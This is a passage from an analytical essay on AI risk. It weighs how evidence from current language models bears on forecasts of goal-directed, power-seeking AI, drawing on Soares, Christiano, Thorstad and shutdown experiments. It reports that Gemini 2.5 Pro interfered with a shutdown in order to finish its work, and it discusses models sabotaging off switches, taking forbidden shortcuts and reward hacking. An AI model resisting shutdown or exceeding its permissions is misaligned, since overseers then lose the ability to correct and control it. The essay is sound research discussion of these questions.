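S is about systems capable of catastrophe, and one might expect these to be reliable even if other systems are not. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the main argument for this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

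Soares thinks a system can complete long real-world projects only if it keeps returning to its target, because such projects keep running into surprises. When he wrote, AI systems were poor at long tasks and showed few signs of wanting anything, and he called these "more-or-less the same fact". A reviewer compared someone who is relieved that language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own with an investor who is disappointed that they can't run a company. Both are reacting to the same limitation, so fixing it for the investor would also remove the other person's reason for relief.

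Some made-up figures show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 100 systems have a harmful goal and a plan with 20 steps, none of which they can retry. Twenty of the systems complete each step 99% of the time, and the other 80 do so 80% of the time. About 16 of the reliable systems finish the plan, compared with about one of the others. Reliable systems account for about 95% of the completed plans, although they are a fifth of the systems. Someone who accepts this reasoning can see widespread violations and still be confident of S. The violations would support a more reassuring forecast, that dangerous systems are rarer or further away.

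The reply is much weaker for short plans. If the harm takes only one step, such as deleting a hospital's records, about 20 of the reliable systems and 64 of the unreliable ones succeed, so the unreliable systems cause about three-quarters of the harm.

Running many copies also weakens the reply. A single 80% system has about a 1% chance of finishing the 20-step plan, but if 100 copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 69%. This figure is probably too high for a real case, because the failures would alert people and copies of one model are likely to share its habits, so they might all stop at the same step.

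People can also supply the planning. In the discussion of Soares's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a model can propose good strategies when asked without wanting the result. A person could ask it for the next step, carry out the step, and ask again, so the model would only need to answer questions well. Another commenter compared this arrangement to a corporation, which can achieve a long-run aim even though its parts do not want to. Such an arrangement could cause severe harm, but that would not confirm that machines seek power of their own accord, because the person chose the goal and kept pursuing it.

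A program can take the person's place by repeatedly prompting the model and passing its answers to other software. One commenter observed that the whole system might then have worrying wants even if the model alone has none. Tests of the model alone could therefore find many violations even if the whole system commits few.

Organizations show that a powerful system need not be very coherent. Hägele and colleagues include a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. These are only impressions, but governments and companies often fail to act on what their staff know, and some have done immense damage anyway.

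Even a system reliable enough to carry out long plans may be reliable only in a certain domain. A commenter on Soares's essay said that a chess program plans far ahead but does nothing to stop you from overturning the board. Soares regards chess as a limited case of wanting, and expects that a more general system would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. Another commenter predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks without any tendency to pursue goals across situations.

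Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more, so by Soares's definition they already want to finish them. It is less clear that this persistence extends to resisting shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with a shutdown that would have interrupted its work, as Soares would expect, but stopped when its instructions clearly put shutdown first.

### One standard for violations and resistance

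If today's models are too different from dangerous systems for their violations to matter, their resistance to shutdown shouldn't matter much either. None of these writers states this requirement, but it follows from how updating works. Suppose the violations lower someone's confidence in S only from 80% to 78%, because they think current models are a poor guide to future ones. They then read that a model sabotaged its off switch and raise their confidence to 95%. That increase is reasonable only if the sabotage is more than five times as likely if S is true as if it is false. Someone who thinks current models are a poor guide has no obvious reason to believe this.

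Sceptics also have to treat evidence from artificial tests consistently. If they take a model's indifference to prizes as strong evidence that AI systems lack effective goals, they can't dismiss every case of shutdown resistance as role-play in an artificial test, because the prizes were artificial too.

Ruthenis passes this test. The essay does not cite alarming behaviour by language models as support for the classic worries, and it accepts that a language model trained with the methods of the time would pose no takeover risk even at a thousand times the scale. The reviewer argues that the theories that predict catastrophe from future AI also predict roughly the good behaviour of current systems. On the reviewer's account, catastrophe becomes a serious risk when a system has a complex goal, faces situations that developers can't simulate, and is capable enough to make a catastrophic mistake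 in them. If the theories do predict good behaviour until then, such behaviour is not evidence against them, but it doesn't support them either if rival theories predict it just as confidently.

Thorstad's case against catastrophic power-seeking also draws on a current model. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more medical trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being this system and asked whether it would do the same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence for his main point, that an advanced system need not misunderstand instructions so badly. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-4o would do if it controlled a laboratory, since models don't always act on what they say they should do. A reader who distrusts models' stated preferences because they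 fail to guide behaviour should treat this refusal with similar caution.

Some observations can consistently be given more weight than others. A single case of a model disabling its off switch to finish a task proves that this can happen, while a single case of a model failing to do so doesn't rule it out. The first case may be enough to justify precautions, although it doesn't show that most dangerous systems would do the same. A controlled experiment also deserves more weight than an anecdote, whichever side it helps. For example, the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* is better evidence about means-end reasoning than a transcript of a model pleading to stay on.

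Selecting transcripts is particularly risky when a model's answers vary. Hägele and colleagues show that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time they asked it the same question about being disconnected. With enough attempts, one could probably find a reply to support either side. A fair test would define resistance in advance and report how often it occurs, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they counted every run in which Gemini failed to comply.

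### Assigned goals and emergent preferences

The evidence is easier to reconcile if we distinguish the goals people assign to a model from the preferences it has without instruction. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better for prizes they ranked highly, and Slama and colleagues found that preferences had at most tiny effects on test scores. But models usually pursue tasks that users give them, and in *Instrumental Choices* they were much more likely to take a permitted shortcut when it would help with the task.

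If such preferences are only learned associations, as Slama and colleagues suggest, the way developers train models may explain the contrast. Training rewards a model for doing what the prompt asks, so it connects assigned goals to action. But it may never have rewarded the model for bringing about the outcomes the model ranks highly. The instrumental premise could then be nearly true of assigned goals but false of emergent preferences, unless those preferences are not ends at all.

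If so, a single figure such as 80% combines two different forecasts. Someone might be 90% confident that dangerous systems will reliably take the means to their assigned goals, and 50% confident that they will do so for goals that emerge in training. If the prize experiments have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for emergent goals, they lower the second figure to 33% but give no reason to change the first.

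This matters because many arguments for AI catastrophe concern emergent goals. Soares thinks that a system good at long tasks will pursue some target, but probably not the one its developers intended. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and they came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Pursuing those things used to lead to descendants, but does so less often now that people have birth control. He expects an AI's goals to be a similar mix of things that correlated with success in training.

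The prize experiments are evidence against one version of this worry, that the odd preferences researchers find by asking models to choose between outcomes already work as goals. They are much weaker evidence against Soares's version, in which a goal forms because acting on it brought success. Such a goal would already be linked to action, and it need not appear in any ranking of charities or policies. Christiano thinks that a system trained to earn high reward in many settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanies it. Højmark and colleagues' results with versions of o3 fit this expectation better than the prize experiments do. Slama and colleagues say that they did not study hidden agendas or strategic concealment, and they allow that even shallow preferences might affect behaviour more in larger models.

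Assigned goals create a different risk, that a capable system will carry out a careless or malicious instruction effectively. For this risk, the evidence strengthens the argument, because a model that is better at taking the means to assigned goals can do more harm when it is given a bad one. Russell's cancer story is an extreme example. GPT-4o's answer suggests that models can recognize the worst misreadings, but a model may still take a forbidden shortcut when its instructions give it no acceptable way to fail.

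Christiano doubts that assigned goals can support the usual arguments for catastrophe. If a system wants whatever its prompt asks for, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt, but the usual arguments assume that we can't control or test what an AI wants. He calls it a "sleight of hand" to define a system as wanting whatever long task it completes, and then to infer that it will undermine its safety measures because it wants something. A commenter who sided more with Soares replied that models do want things when suitably prompted, and that wanting comes in degrees.

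Whether a new prompt is enough depends on what the system takes its goal to be. Suppose the operator of the archive system tells it to finish the catalogue and later tells it to stop. If its goal is to do whatever its operator currently asks, it stops. If its goal is the finished catalogue, the new instruction is an obstacle, and the system has the same reason to get around it as it had to disable its off switch. Gemini's obedience to clear shutdown instructions suggests that some current models are closer to the first kind. Such a system is dangerous in another way, because it will also obey anyone who gains control of its prompt.

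The two risks call for different precautions. Developers can reduce the risk from bad instructions by restricting who can give them, limiting what the system can access, and providing an approved way to report that a task can't go ahead. These measures don't remove a goal that training has built into the model, so developers would have to look for such goals directly. Hägele and colleagues argue that their findings make it relatively more important to study badly specified goals and *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted.

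A model could also pursue an emergent goal using abilities it first developed for assigned goals. An agent that plans well for its users already knows how to look for means, get round obstacles and check its work. If further training gave one of its own preferences the role that the prompt has now, it would not have to relearn these skills. Prize experiments run before that training would not predict the change, which is a good reason to follow Zhou and Ackerman's advice and keep testing models' behaviour as their size, design and training change.
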